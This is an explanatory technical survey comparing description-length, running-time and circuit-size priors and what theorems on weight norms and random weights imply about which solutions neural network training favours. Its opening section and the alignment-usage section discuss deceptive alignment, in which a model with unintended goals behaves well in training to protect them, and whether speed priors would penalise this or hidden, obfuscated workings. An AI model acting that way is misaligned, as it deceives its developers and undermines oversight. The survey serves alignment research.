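# Speed, circuit-size and description-length priors in neural network training

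## Program length, running time and circuit size as measures of simplicity

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error on a set of examples. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but produce different outputs for inputs that the examples do not cover. Training returns only one of these settings, which raises the question of what determines the one it returns.

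Theorists usually describe the bias of neural network training toward some solutions as a prior, a weighting over possible solutions that applies before any data arrive. If two solutions fit the data equally well, training is likelier to produce the one with more prior weight. A prior can give less weight to solutions that take more bits to write down, more time to run, or more logic gates to build. People use the word "simplicity" for all three measures, but different measures can rank the same two solutions in opposite orders.

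The ranking matters for two debates about AI safety, one about obfuscation and one about deceptive alignment. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its workings become infeasible to recover. The rewritten program needs extra bits, time or gates, so a prior counts against a network with hidden workings only if it penalizes the resource in question. In deceptive alignment, a model with unintended goals behaves well in training because it reasons that doing so protects those goals. This reasoning takes extra time, which some priors penalize heavily and others hardly at all.

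### Why the data cannot choose

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that a learner needs a prior. Suppose a learner has seen three values of a function that sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, that agree with all three observations. They split evenly over the 19 possible values at 0, with 19^15 functions for each.

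In arithmetic modulo 19, the three points fit both f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), but the first function gives 0 at x = 0 and the second gives 9. A learner that weights all functions equally has no reason to prefer either, and its guess at 0 is no better than chance. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because learning from them what kind of function to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. The preference has to come from outside the data. One option is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simpler function, but this requires a definition of "simpler".

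### Charging for length

The best-known definition is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal computer U, one that can run any program, and write ℓ(p) for the length of program p in bits. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

A function with finitely many inputs fits this definition too, since listing its outputs in order gives a single string, its truth table. The description-length prior gives x a weight of 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit of program halves the weight.

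Ray Solomonoff's original version from the 1960s adds up 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p that prints x. This sum is the probability that U prints x when coin flips supply its program. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, recall the theorem that the negative logarithm of Solomonoff's sum differs from K(x) by at most a constant, which makes the two versions nearly interchangeable. No valid program is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs is at most 1.

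K has well-known drawbacks. It depends on the choice of U, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior becomes a preference for short descriptions in a suitably chosen language. No algorithm can compute K, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs halt, so experimenters use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues, whose work is discussed in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression.

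Most importantly here, K ignores running time. A 200-bit program counts as 200 bits even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that Solomonoff's prior, which also ignores running time, gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

### Charging for time

Leonid Levin had already defined a measure that counts both. If program p takes t(p, x) steps to print x, then

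Kt(x) = min over p of { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) }

The logarithm keeps the penalty for running time very small. Doubling the running time adds one bit, and a trillion steps add about 40. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, still use Levin's definition, with the logarithm rounded up, and note that measures of this kind permit exponentially long computations.

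The logarithm in Kt(x) comes from a search procedure. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a version called FAST, which works in phases. Phase i runs every program p of length ℓ(p) at most i for 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps, so a program one bit longer gets half the time. A program finishes printing x in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the total time before x first appears. Adding one bit to a program counts the same as doubling its running time because either change doubles the work of the search.

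Schmidhuber built his Speed Prior on FAST. He began from a postulate: the total prior probability of everything that the best method cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. The definition that follows from it is

S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase i. In other words, pick phase i with probability 2^(−i), draw a program by coin flips, and see whether x comes out.

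This form hides how much the prior charges for what. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote it, up to a constant factor, as a single sum over programs that print x:

S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

The Speed Prior therefore penalizes a program by twice its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Length counts twice because a longer program is less likely to come up in the coin flips and also gets less time in each phase. So the Speed Prior penalizes length more heavily, relative to running time, than Levin's Kt does. Filan and colleagues also proposed a variant, the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), which uses exactly the same penalty as Kt.

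The name "speed prior" still makes sense for sequences that keep growing, which Schmidhuber had in mind. In *The New AI*, he described the prior as based on the fastest way of describing an object, in contrast to measures based on the shortest. As a sequence lengthens, the program that generates it stays the same size while its running time increases without limit, and programs slower than the best one by a growing factor contribute a vanishing share of the prior. For a network that learns one fixed function, the description may take thousands or millions of bits and the logarithm of the running time only a few dozen, so length dominates.

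A third measure, KT, adds the running time itself to the program's length, where Kt adds only its logarithm. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (Allender, Grochow and colleagues, 2017) defines KT for a program that receives a position i and returns the i-th bit of x, and the running time is the number of steps the program needs to return that bit. A billion steps add a billion to KT but only about 30 to Kt.

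Any usable speed prior over programs must penalize length in some way as well as running time. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out in a forum post, *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), that the speed of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is not enough by itself to give a proper probability distribution. If a program is a table of instructions, infinitely many programs halt within ten steps, because one can always append instructions that the run never reaches. A prior based only on time would give all of them the same positive weight, and the total would be infinite.

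### Charging for gates

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates wired without loops, so each gate acts once for each input. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the time the circuit takes if gates work in parallel. A circuit-size prior gives a function f a weight of 2^(−C(f)), where C(f) is the size of the smallest circuit that computes f. There are only finitely many functions on a fixed number of input bits, so the weights have a finite sum.

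Wyeth and Sturtivant construct such a prior over circuits. Their idea is to choose a size g with probability 2^(−(g+1)) and then draw a circuit of that size uniformly. The uniform draw is necessary because the number of circuits with g gates grows like g^g or faster, so giving each one a weight of 2^(−g) would make the total infinite. They see three advantages over Solomonoff's prior: the definition of a circuit needs no universal machine, every circuit halts, and one can in principle find the smallest circuit by trying them all.

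Their construction also limits the errors of a predictor that always uses the smallest circuit that fits the answers so far. Leaving aside ties between circuits of equal size, each error forces the smallest fitting circuit to grow by at least one gate, so the total number of errors cannot exceed C(f) for the true function f. Such a predictor generalises well when the true function has a small circuit, but the bound is of little use when the function needs a large one.

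### Converting programs into circuits and back

A program can repeat the same few instructions a million times in a loop. A circuit has no loops, so the loop must be unrolled into a million copies of its gates, connected in sequence. Pippenger and Fischer (1979) proved in *Relations Among Complexity Measures* that t steps of computation on a Turing machine with one-dimensional tapes fit into a circuit of size proportional to t log t.

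The obvious construction needs more gates, about t², because it lays out the machine's whole memory once for every time step, and a machine can use up to t memory cells in t steps. *Oblivious Turing Machines and a Crock* (2009) credits John Savage with a bound of that order in 1972. The better construction first rewrites the machine so that the position of its read-write head at each step no longer depends on the input. The circuit's designer then knows in advance which cell is in use at each step and needs gates for that cell only. The rewriting lengthens the run by a factor of about log t, which is where the logarithm in the final bound comes from.

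Turning a circuit into a program is easier, because the program can list the gates in order and name the two earlier gates or inputs that feed each one. In a circuit of s gates, each name takes about log₂ s bits, so the list takes on the order of s log s bits. *A note on dimensions of polynomial size circuits* states essentially this bound for KT, which also counts running time. A small circuit therefore guarantees a short program, which is what Hubinger means by saying that circuit size has an implicit simplicity prior inside it.

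A short program does not, in turn, guarantee a small circuit. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 input bits to one output bit, while Wyeth and Sturtivant's counting argument allows at most about 2^806,000 circuits with 30,000 gates, so nearly all of these functions need more. A program could go through the functions in order, check each against every circuit of up to 30,000 gates, and print the first function that none of them computes. The program is short, so the function has small K, but by construction it needs more than 30,000 gates. In this extreme case Kt is large too, because the search takes at least roughly 2^800,000 steps, which add about 800,000 bits to Kt. Kt differs greatly from K only when the running time is astronomical.

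Allender and colleagues state that KT complexity and circuit size are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a polynomial in the other and the number of input bits. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) gives explicit bounds. If a function with m input bits has KT complexity κ and circuit size s, then s is at most a constant times κ²(κ² + m), and κ is at most a constant times s²(log s + log m). These bounds are loose, and Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that the two measures do not capture quite the same idea, but the measures can be grouped together for broad comparisons.

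### A loop against a lookup table

Suppose the inputs have 20 bits and the correct one-bit answer comes from applying a fixed scrambling step to the input a million times. The step takes 500 gates. Its wiring repeats the same few gates at every bit position, so 1,000 bits of program are enough for both the step and the loop. Irregular wiring would take up to about 9,000 bits to list, but this would not change the conclusions below. One run takes about 500 × 1,000,000 = 5 × 10^8 elementary operations.

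The alternative is to store every answer in a table of 2^20 one-bit entries, or about 1.05 million bits. Looking up an entry takes almost no time. As a circuit, the table is a tree of selectors, each using three gates to choose between two values based on one input bit. Building all 256 possible functions of the last three input bits once takes fewer than 1,000 gates, and choosing among them takes 2^17 − 1 selectors, for a total of about 400,000 gates.

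| Measure | Loop | Lookup table | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length (K) | 1,000 | 1.05 million | Loop |
| Length + log₂ of time (Kt) | about 1,030 | 1.05 million | Loop |
| Twice the length + log₂ of time (Schmidhuber's Speed Prior) | about 2,030 | 2.1 million | Loop |
| Length + time (KT) | 5 × 10^8 | about 10^6 | Table |
| Number of gates | 5 × 10^8 | about 4 × 10^5 | Table |
| Circuit depth, if each step is ten gates deep | 10^7 | about 40 | Table |

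In the first three rows, the loop beats the table by at least a million bits, and each extra bit halves the prior weight. The loop's half a billion steps add only 29 bits to its Kt value. Printing the whole table, as the definition for strings strictly requires, would add another 20. But in the gate-count row, the table is over a thousand times smaller than the loop. So Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, despite its name, is close to description length and far from circuit size.

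A table doubles in size with every extra input bit. At about 30 bits it needs as many gates as the loop, and at 40 bits it needs several hundred times more, so counting gates then also favours the loop. But a solution only has to fit the training examples. By Wyeth and Sturtivant's estimate, hard-coding one answer takes at most two gates per input bit, so storing a million examples with 40-bit inputs takes at most 80 million gates, well below the loop's 500 million. That circuit is right on every training example but need not be right on any other input. A prior on gates can therefore favour memorising over computing when the computation is long and the data are few.

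### What alignment writers mean by "speed prior"

People who write about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use the term "speed prior" more loosely than Schmidhuber did. Hubinger says he means a class of priors, which includes mixtures of circuit size and circuit depth, and mixtures of description length and running time, where the running time may be the maximum over all inputs or an average. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* proposes penalties that developers could add during training, based on the total size of the network, the average number of computations per task, or an estimate of the network's depth as a circuit. By contrast, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from April 2022, lists simplicity, speed, circuit size and circuit depth as separate priors.

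The loose usage produces statements that are true in one sense and false in another. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* says that the Speed Prior yields circuits that memorise the results of expensive calculations in lookup tables. In the example above, that is true of priors on gate count and depth, but Schmidhuber's prior does the opposite. Hubinger also warns that speed priors encourage lookup tables, as well as loop inlining, where a solution keeps only as many copies of a loop as the training data required and fails when a new case needs more. In his example, spheres bouncing in a box mostly hit their near neighbours during training. A description-length prior should favour the general rule for collisions, because singling out local ones takes extra code. A speed prior favours a solution that saves time by never checking distant pairs, which fails once the spheres mix. He adds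 that a circuit-size prior would still generalise within each region, and that more varied training data would fix much of the problem.

Readers of Hubinger's post objected that it mixed circuits with programs. One commenter disputed his argument from double descent, the finding that as networks grow, performance on new data gets worse around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then improves again. Hubinger had equated model size with speed, so choosing the fastest network that fits would mean choosing one near the size where performance gets worse. The commenter replied that these experiments vary a network's width, and that networks of equal depth run at about the same speed. Both can be right, since Hubinger is counting gates and the commenter is counting depth, and Hubinger grants that his argument fails for depth. Another commenter pointed out that a table is not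 always the shallowest circuit. A function that returns the last input bit needs almost no depth, but a table for it still needs a tree of selectors.

A prior that combines running time and description length must also specify how much running time counts the same as one bit of description. Levin's measure adds one bit each time the running time doubles. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* treats this exchange rate as an unknown that depends on the design of the network and its training, and its conclusion about deception depends on the rate. In the example, if the penalty for time is proportional to the number of steps, the prior favors the loop when one bit is equivalent to more than about 480 steps, and the table when it is equivalent to fewer.

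It is also unclear how any of these penalties would apply to an ordinary neural network. Its designers fix the number of layers and units before training starts, so possible solutions differ only in their weights, and all take the same time to run and use the same hardware. The weight norm, which measures the total size of the weights, is a natural candidate for what training penalizes. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links the smallest possible norm to description length, and reports that Jacot (2025) had linked it to circuit size. A looped network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, could run the million-step loop above without additional weights, while an ordinary network would need new ones for every step.

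## Proofs about the smallest weights that compute a function

The possible solutions of an ordinary network differ only in their weights, so preferring some solutions means preferring some weights. The most familiar preference is for small weights. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. In its original form, this is the same as adding a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the error that training reduces. A weight then stays large only if it lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Large modern networks are usually trained with a variant that only approximates such a penalty.

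Training tends to favour small weights even without weight decay. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat lists other influences that favour them, including the randomness of the updates, the choice of starting weights, noise added to the inputs, and stopping training early. He also points to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right. Weight decay alone can cause this change, without additional training examples.

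If training favours small weights, then a function that needs large weights is at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute the function. Researchers have worked out what this smallest norm measures for several kinds of network, and the answer changes with the design of the network. The norms in question mostly have the form

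‖θ‖ₚᵖ = Σᵢ |θᵢ|ᵖ

where θ stands for all the weights together. Weight decay corresponds to p = 2, and p = 1 simply adds up the sizes of the weights.

### Two-layer networks and short formulas

The easiest case is a network so restricted that its weights can be read as a logical formula. Any function from several bits to one bit can be written as a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins clauses with OR. Each clause joins some of the input bits, or their negations, with AND. For example, the exclusive-or of two bits is "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

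Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied two-layer networks whose weights take only a few discrete values. He and his colleagues proved a one-to-one correspondence between these networks and DNF formulas. Each hidden unit corresponds to a clause, and its non-zero input weights determine which bits appear in that clause. The smallest weight norm at which such a network can compute a function f therefore gives the length of the shortest DNF formula for f, written K_DNF(f).

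Weight decay of strength λ then multiplies the probability of each function that fits the data by about e^(−λ·K_DNF(f)). The derivation assumes that, for each function, the weight settings with the smallest norm account for most of its probability. The result has the same form as a description-length prior, with formula length in place of program length.

Mingard tested this on functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. Some target functions were parities, which return 1 if an odd number of the first k bits are 1. The shortest DNF formula for the parity of four bits has eight clauses of four bits each, and with weight decay, the network learned exactly this formula. Weight decay improved accuracy on new inputs for parities of up to four bits, but not for parities of more bits, because their formulas were too long. For the parity of all seven bits, more training data lowered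 accuracy on new inputs. The main experiments used a random sampling algorithm, since ordinary gradient descent does not work on discrete weights.

Parity also shows how narrow this measure is. A formula for the parity of seven bits needs 64 clauses of seven bits each, or 448 entries. A circuit can compute it with six exclusive-ors in a row, each made of four AND, OR and NOT gates, or 24 gates in total. For 20 bits, the formula has about 10.5 million entries and the circuit has 76 gates. The circuit is smaller because it can reuse intermediate results, which a two-layer network has too few layers to do.

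### Residual networks and small circuits

A residual network has many layers, each with its own weights, and each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, first posted November 2025, revised March 2026) relates these weights to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that approximates the function the network computes.

Jacot does not use the sum of squares. In his measure, a weight counts for more if the output depends on it more strongly. The simplest version is

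R_lin(θ) = Σᵢ |θᵢ| · sᵢ

where sᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to weight i, meaning the typical size of the derivative of the output with respect to θᵢ over the inputs. A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little to R_lin. The measure also ignores some changes that make no difference to the function. For example, halving all the weights into a hidden unit and doubling all the weights out of it leaves the output of a standard residual network unchanged. Each sensitivity then changes in the opposite proportion to its weight, so R_lin stays the same, while the sum of squares generally does not.

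A network with a small R_lin can lose most of its connections without much effect on its output. Jacot's argument for this uses random pruning:

1. Multiply each weight θᵢ by Pᵢ/λᵢ, where Pᵢ is a random whole number with average λᵢ, drawn from a Poisson distribution. The weight keeps its value on average, but if λᵢ is small, it usually becomes zero.
2. To a first approximation, the expected squared change in the output is Σᵢ θᵢ²sᵢ²/λᵢ. The expected number of weights that survive is at most Σᵢ λᵢ.
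3. Choose λᵢ in proportion to |θᵢ|sᵢ, so that the weights that matter most are the likeliest to survive. With λᵢ = R_lin·|θᵢ|sᵢ/ε², the typical change in the output is ε, and at most R_lin²/ε² connections survive on average.

For example, if R_lin is 20 and the acceptable error ε is 0.1, about 40,000 connections are enough, whether the original network had a million weights or a billion. Each remaining connection needs a modest number of gates, so a circuit of roughly R_lin²/ε² gates can approximate the original network to within ε.

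This argument is heuristic, because the first approximation can fail when pruning changes many weights drastically. To make it rigorous, Jacot replaces R_lin with a stricter measure R, which also limits how much an error in one layer can grow before it reaches the output. R_lin is at most twice R.

Jacot also converts circuits into residual networks, representing true and false as 1 and −1 and replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum and NOT with a change of sign. Each operation needs only a few hidden units. Minimum and maximum never amplify a change in their inputs, so sensitivities stay bounded however deep the circuit is, and each gate adds a limited amount to R.

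#### The squared gap

Converting a circuit to a network and then back to a circuit can square the number of gates. A circuit for a real-valued function usually needs more gates to be more accurate. If it needs ε^(−ω) gates to reach an error of ε, for some ω above 1, then Jacot's construction gives a network with R of about ε^(1−ω), leaving aside constants, logarithms and some conditions on the function. Pruning that network gives a circuit of up to R²/ε² = ε^(−2ω) gates, which is the square of the original number. With ω = 3 and ε = 0.1, a circuit of 1,000 gates becomes a network with R of about 100, and then a circuit of up to a million gates.

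Minimising R therefore guarantees a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest circuit's size. This is a weak guarantee against obfuscation. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the bound does not exclude a solution 1,000 times larger, which could compute the same function much less directly.

R limits how abruptly both the network's intermediate results and its final output can change. Jacot therefore thinks the full square may be necessary only for functions whose best circuits have very irregular intermediate results. He obtains a much better rate for functions built by composing smooth steps. If the hardest step has 20 inputs and is differentiable once, his exponent is 23, compared with 40 from the general bound and a best possible value of 20. Cryptographic circuits are designed to scramble their intermediate results, so the functions they compute may need the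 full square.

R differs from a pure count of gates in two other ways. R is small only for fairly smooth functions, so a function that jumps suddenly from 0 to 1 can have a large R even if a tiny circuit computes it. The bound for turning circuits into networks also uses a modified gate count that favours shallow circuits with many gates per layer. Jacot thinks this modification probably comes from his method of proof. If it is necessary, R also mildly penalises depth, and therefore running time.

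#### When the problem becomes convex

No known algorithm finds the smallest circuit for a function much faster than trying all circuits. Jacot shows that a version of this problem becomes convex for functions that are hard enough to approximate, meaning that an error of ε takes about ε^(−γ) gates with γ > 2. Jacot calls this the "harder than Monte Carlo" regime because the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average from random samples, takes about ε^(−2) samples to reach an error of ε.

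In this regime, an average of many functions with small circuits also has a small circuit. Computing every function in the average would take too many gates, so Jacot's proof picks functions at random and combines circuits of different accuracy. It uses many crude circuits, which are small, and progressively fewer circuits as accuracy increases, with the more accurate ones correcting the errors of the crude ones. When γ is above 2, the most accurate circuits account for most of the gates, and the construction needs only a bounded number of them. The average then needs at most a constant factor more gates than a single function, however many functions are averaged.

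Convexity is useful because a search that improves its solution step by step on a convex problem cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Jacot estimates that large language models are far inside the regime, with γ at about 18, based on how slowly their test error falls as the amount of data grows. However, he proves convexity for functions, while gradient descent works on weights. He has not proved that gradient descent finds weights with a small R, and says that this will require studying how training unfolds. Weight decay also lowers the plain sum of squares rather than directly minimising R.

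Jacot says that even a learner that always found the smallest circuit would do worse than one that found the shortest program on tasks where the solution's running time is much larger than its description length. One example is the million-step loop from the previous section, whose program is about 1,000 bits long but takes 500 million operations to run.

### Looped transformers and short programs

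Musat studied a network that can run such a loop. A transformer, the design behind most language models, consists of blocks that exchange information between positions in a text and then process each position separately. His network is a transformer with a single block, which it applies repeatedly until one of its outputs signals that the computation has finished. It gains one position at each step, so it never runs out of memory. Its weights have fixed precision, meaning each is a multiple of some small number δ and lies between fixed limits. Without this condition, a single weight could store unlimited information in its decimal places.

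For any such network, Musat proves that the smallest norm that computes a function f satisfies

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the symbol ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The theorem holds for every p from 1 upwards, so it includes the sum of squares used in weight decay. The left side is never smaller than the number of non-zero weights, because each non-zero weight has a size of at least δ. When nearly all of the non-zero weights have exactly that size, the two are almost equal.

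#### From weights to a program

One half of the proof shows that a network with a small norm has a short description. Suppose the network has N non-zero weights. Units with no non-zero incoming weights do nothing, so removing them leaves at most about N units. A program can then simulate the network from a list of its non-zero weights, using about log₂ N bits for each weight's position and a bounded number of bits for its value. The program is therefore about N log₂ N bits long. K(f) cannot be larger than this, so N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

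#### From a program to weights

The other half shows how to store a program in very few weights. With fixed precision, the value of a weight can hold only a few bits, so Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large square matrix that is mostly zeros. Each choice of positions corresponds to a different string of bits, and each non-zero entry carries many bits because there are many possible positions.

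The network also has to read the matrix. Musat gives it a row pointer and a column pointer. On each pass through the loop, the network reads the entry at the pointers and moves to the next one. After recovering the program, the network runs it on a simulated universal computer, whose weights are the same for every program. A matrix that stores a program this way would probably look like noise, so the smallest weights that compute a function may be hard to interpret.

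#### How large the numbers are

For a function whose shortest program is one million bits long, the formula gives 1,000,000/log₂ 1,000,000, or about 50,000 non-zero weights. This figure ignores terms that become unimportant only for much longer programs. At one million bits, the matrix in Musat's construction has about 2,500 rows and columns, with about 375,000 non-zero entries, and the part that reads it needs up to 28,000 further weights. Choosing the matrix size for this program length would bring the total below 200,000, still well above 50,000.

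The difference is even larger for the norm itself, because the entries of the matrix have size δ while most of the weights that read it have size 1. If δ is 1/256 and p is 2, the 375,000 stored entries add only about 6 to the sum of squares, while the reading part adds about 22,700. This problem doesn't affect the theorem, which holds δ fixed while K(f) grows without limit. At realistic sizes, the construction's norm still grows with the length of the program, but it is thousands of times larger than the formula gives.

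#### Weight decay as compression

Musat also shows that if training with weight decay finds the best possible balance between fitting the data and keeping the norm small, then for increasingly complex tasks the solution compresses the data almost as well as the best solution under the description-length prior. The strength of the weight decay has to match the complexity of the task, growing with the logarithm of the total number of bits needed to describe the solution and the data.

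However, the result does not make the weight norm a description-length prior. The number of functions that a network can compute with N non-zero weights grows roughly like N^N, so a prior that falls by a constant factor for each additional weight would sum to infinity. The same is true of a prior that falls by a constant factor for each additional gate in a circuit. Musat's equivalence also covers only the smallest weights, and he found no simple counterpart for weights drawn at random.

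### Separate weights pay for every step

Jacot's and Musat's results are compatible, because a computation can reuse the same weights in Musat's looped networks but not in Jacot's residual networks. To run the million-step loop, a looped network needs the weights for the 1,000-bit program only once. By Musat's formula, that takes about 100 non-zero weights, plus the fixed part that runs programs. A residual network has to carry out each step in a different layer, so it needs a million copies of the weights for one step, and every copy adds to the norm.

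More generally, a network without loops or any other weight sharing uses each weight once per input. If its weights have fixed precision and N of them are non-zero, the network is a circuit of N gates, up to a modest factor. So if a function has no small circuit, no such network can compute it with few non-zero weights, even if a short program can.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, reach the same distinction from a different starting point. They ask how many bits standard compression methods need to describe the weights of a transformer that runs a given program. They put the program in a series of adjustable inputs placed before the real input, and the layers act as a computer that runs it. The description takes about as many bits as the program, plus the logarithm of the available memory, if all the layers share their weights, the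 weights are rounded to a few values, and the series is no longer than necessary. If none of these conditions holds, the bound on the description's length grows in proportion to the memory and the running time.

In principle, a network with repeated layers could have a short description even if the layers don't share weights. The description could consist of one layer's weights and a note that the next million layers are the same. Weight norms and most methods of compressing weights can't shorten the description this way, because they treat each weight separately. Under these measures, repeated steps add little only if the designer has built the network so that its layers share weights.

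The choice between looped and separate weights affects how strongly training would penalize an obfuscated solution. Suppose an obfuscated program is only a few thousand bits longer than the plain one but takes a million times as many steps. In a looped network, the smallest norm that could run the obfuscated program would be hardly larger than for the plain one. In a network with separate weights, the obfuscated program would need about a million times as many weights. If the obfuscated program were much longer but not much slower, even a looped network would need a larger norm to run it.

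### The best solution and the one that training finds

These theorems all describe the solution that is best by some measure, but training may not reach it. Shaw and colleagues tested this with a training objective that rewards short descriptions, instead of relying on weight decay. The objective is the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to describe the correct answers once the network is known. A network that captures a real pattern in the data needs few bits for the answers, but this lowers the total only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe the network.

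They call such an objective asymptotically optimal if, as the network's running time and memory increase, its best solution compresses any dataset as well as the shortest program does, up to a constant. They prove that such objectives exist for transformers and that one of them is suitable for gradient descent. This objective describes the weights in groups, and a weight takes few bits if its value is close to one of a few common values in its group. Their proof relies on layers that share weights, since otherwise the number of weights to describe would increase with running time.

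Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of bit sequences, then tested them on sequences longer than those in training. They also built a solution by hand, using a tool that translates programs into transformer weights, and started one of the networks from it.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer sequences |
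|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Under the new objective, the solution built by hand took over 3,000 times fewer bits than the one that training found from random weights, and it was the only one that worked on longer sequences. Gradient descent therefore failed to find a correct solution that scored far better on the objective. A simpler network showed part of the problem. The weights in its hand-built solution cluster tightly around several common values, but training from random weights merged these clusters into a single broad one, so the weights took more bits to describe.

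This result covers one small task and one objective, and a better training method might do better. Still, it shows that training can fail to find a short program even when the objective strongly favors one. Musat's result on weight decay assumes that training reaches the best solution, so the same caution applies. Mingard's experiments were more encouraging because his sampling algorithm found the shortest formulas for simple parities, but his networks had only seven inputs and discrete weights.

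### Ordinary transformers and chain of thought

None of these theorems applies exactly to the language models in common use. Like Jacot's residual networks, an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, and it runs each layer once to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A calculation with many sequential steps therefore needs different weights for each step, and it cannot have more steps than the layers allow. This is an argument by analogy, because Jacot's proof does not cover attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

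Unlike a circuit, a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it can repeat a calculation at 1,000 positions without additional weights. The equivalent circuit would need separate gates for each position. The weight norm of an ordinary transformer therefore reflects the number of different steps it performs in sequence, but not how many times it repeats a step in parallel. For such a network, circuit size overestimates the weight norm needed for parallel repetition, and description length underestimates the weight norm needed for a long sequence of steps.

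Chain of thought lets a model do longer computations without more weights. The model writes intermediate results as text before it answers, and reads them back as it continues. It uses the same weights for every token, so it can take more steps by writing more tokens. In the example of the million-step loop, a model could write down the 20-bit result of each step and compute the next one from it. This would take 20 million bits of text, but the weights would only have to contain the rule for a single step.

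Models that use chain of thought are therefore closer to Musat's looped networks. Musat cites proofs that transformers can perform any computation if they can write enough intermediate text, even when their weights have fixed precision. He expects his theorem to extend to most looped designs with this ability. Shaw and colleagues likewise expect that additional tokens can replace shared layers in their construction, but they leave the proof to future work. A penalty on text length would again penalize running time, but it would have to be added to training separately, because the weight norm does not depend on how many tokens the model writes.

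The two regimes can apply to the same model. Whatever it computes within a single token has to fit into its layers, and each step there needs its own weights. A longer sequence of steps has to pass through the written text, because a finished result can only return to the first layer that way. Looped language models, which Musat says are gaining adoption, avoid this restriction by running their layers again on their internal results, so a long computation can use few weights without appearing in the text.

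## Proofs and sampling experiments on randomly drawn weights

Training may favour a function even if its smallest weights are not especially small, because many different weight settings may compute it. Suppose someone draws all of a network's weights at random, as most training runs do at the start, and records which function the network computes. After many draws, each function f has an estimated probability:

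P(f) = share of random weight settings for which the network computes f

These probabilities add up to 1, so P(f) is a proper prior, unlike the priors one might build from the minimum weight norm. P(f) depends on the network's design and on the distribution of the random weights. Researchers can estimate it and see which functions it favours without deciding in advance what counts as simple.

### Whether training resembles random sampling

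P(f) is informative about training only if training chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to P(f). A procedure called guess-and-check does this exactly, by drawing new random weights until the network gets every training example right. This amounts to Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior.

If the correct function has probability p, guess-and-check finds it after about 1/p draws on average, so it tries at most about 1/p wrong functions first. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that the number of examples needed to rule these out grows with log(1/p). If p = 2^(−100), guess-and-check would take far too long to run, but the number of examples it needs is proportional to log₂(1/p), which is only 100.

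Gradient descent is much faster than drawing weights at random, but it might favour different functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, cite a 2021 comparison by some of the same researchers in which the two methods found functions with similar probabilities across many datasets and network designs. Pakman and colleagues object that the argument behind that comparison relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the Bayesian distribution. A sampler needs an unrealistically long time to explore the whole weight space, and gradient descent also departs from Bayesian probabilities at small scales.

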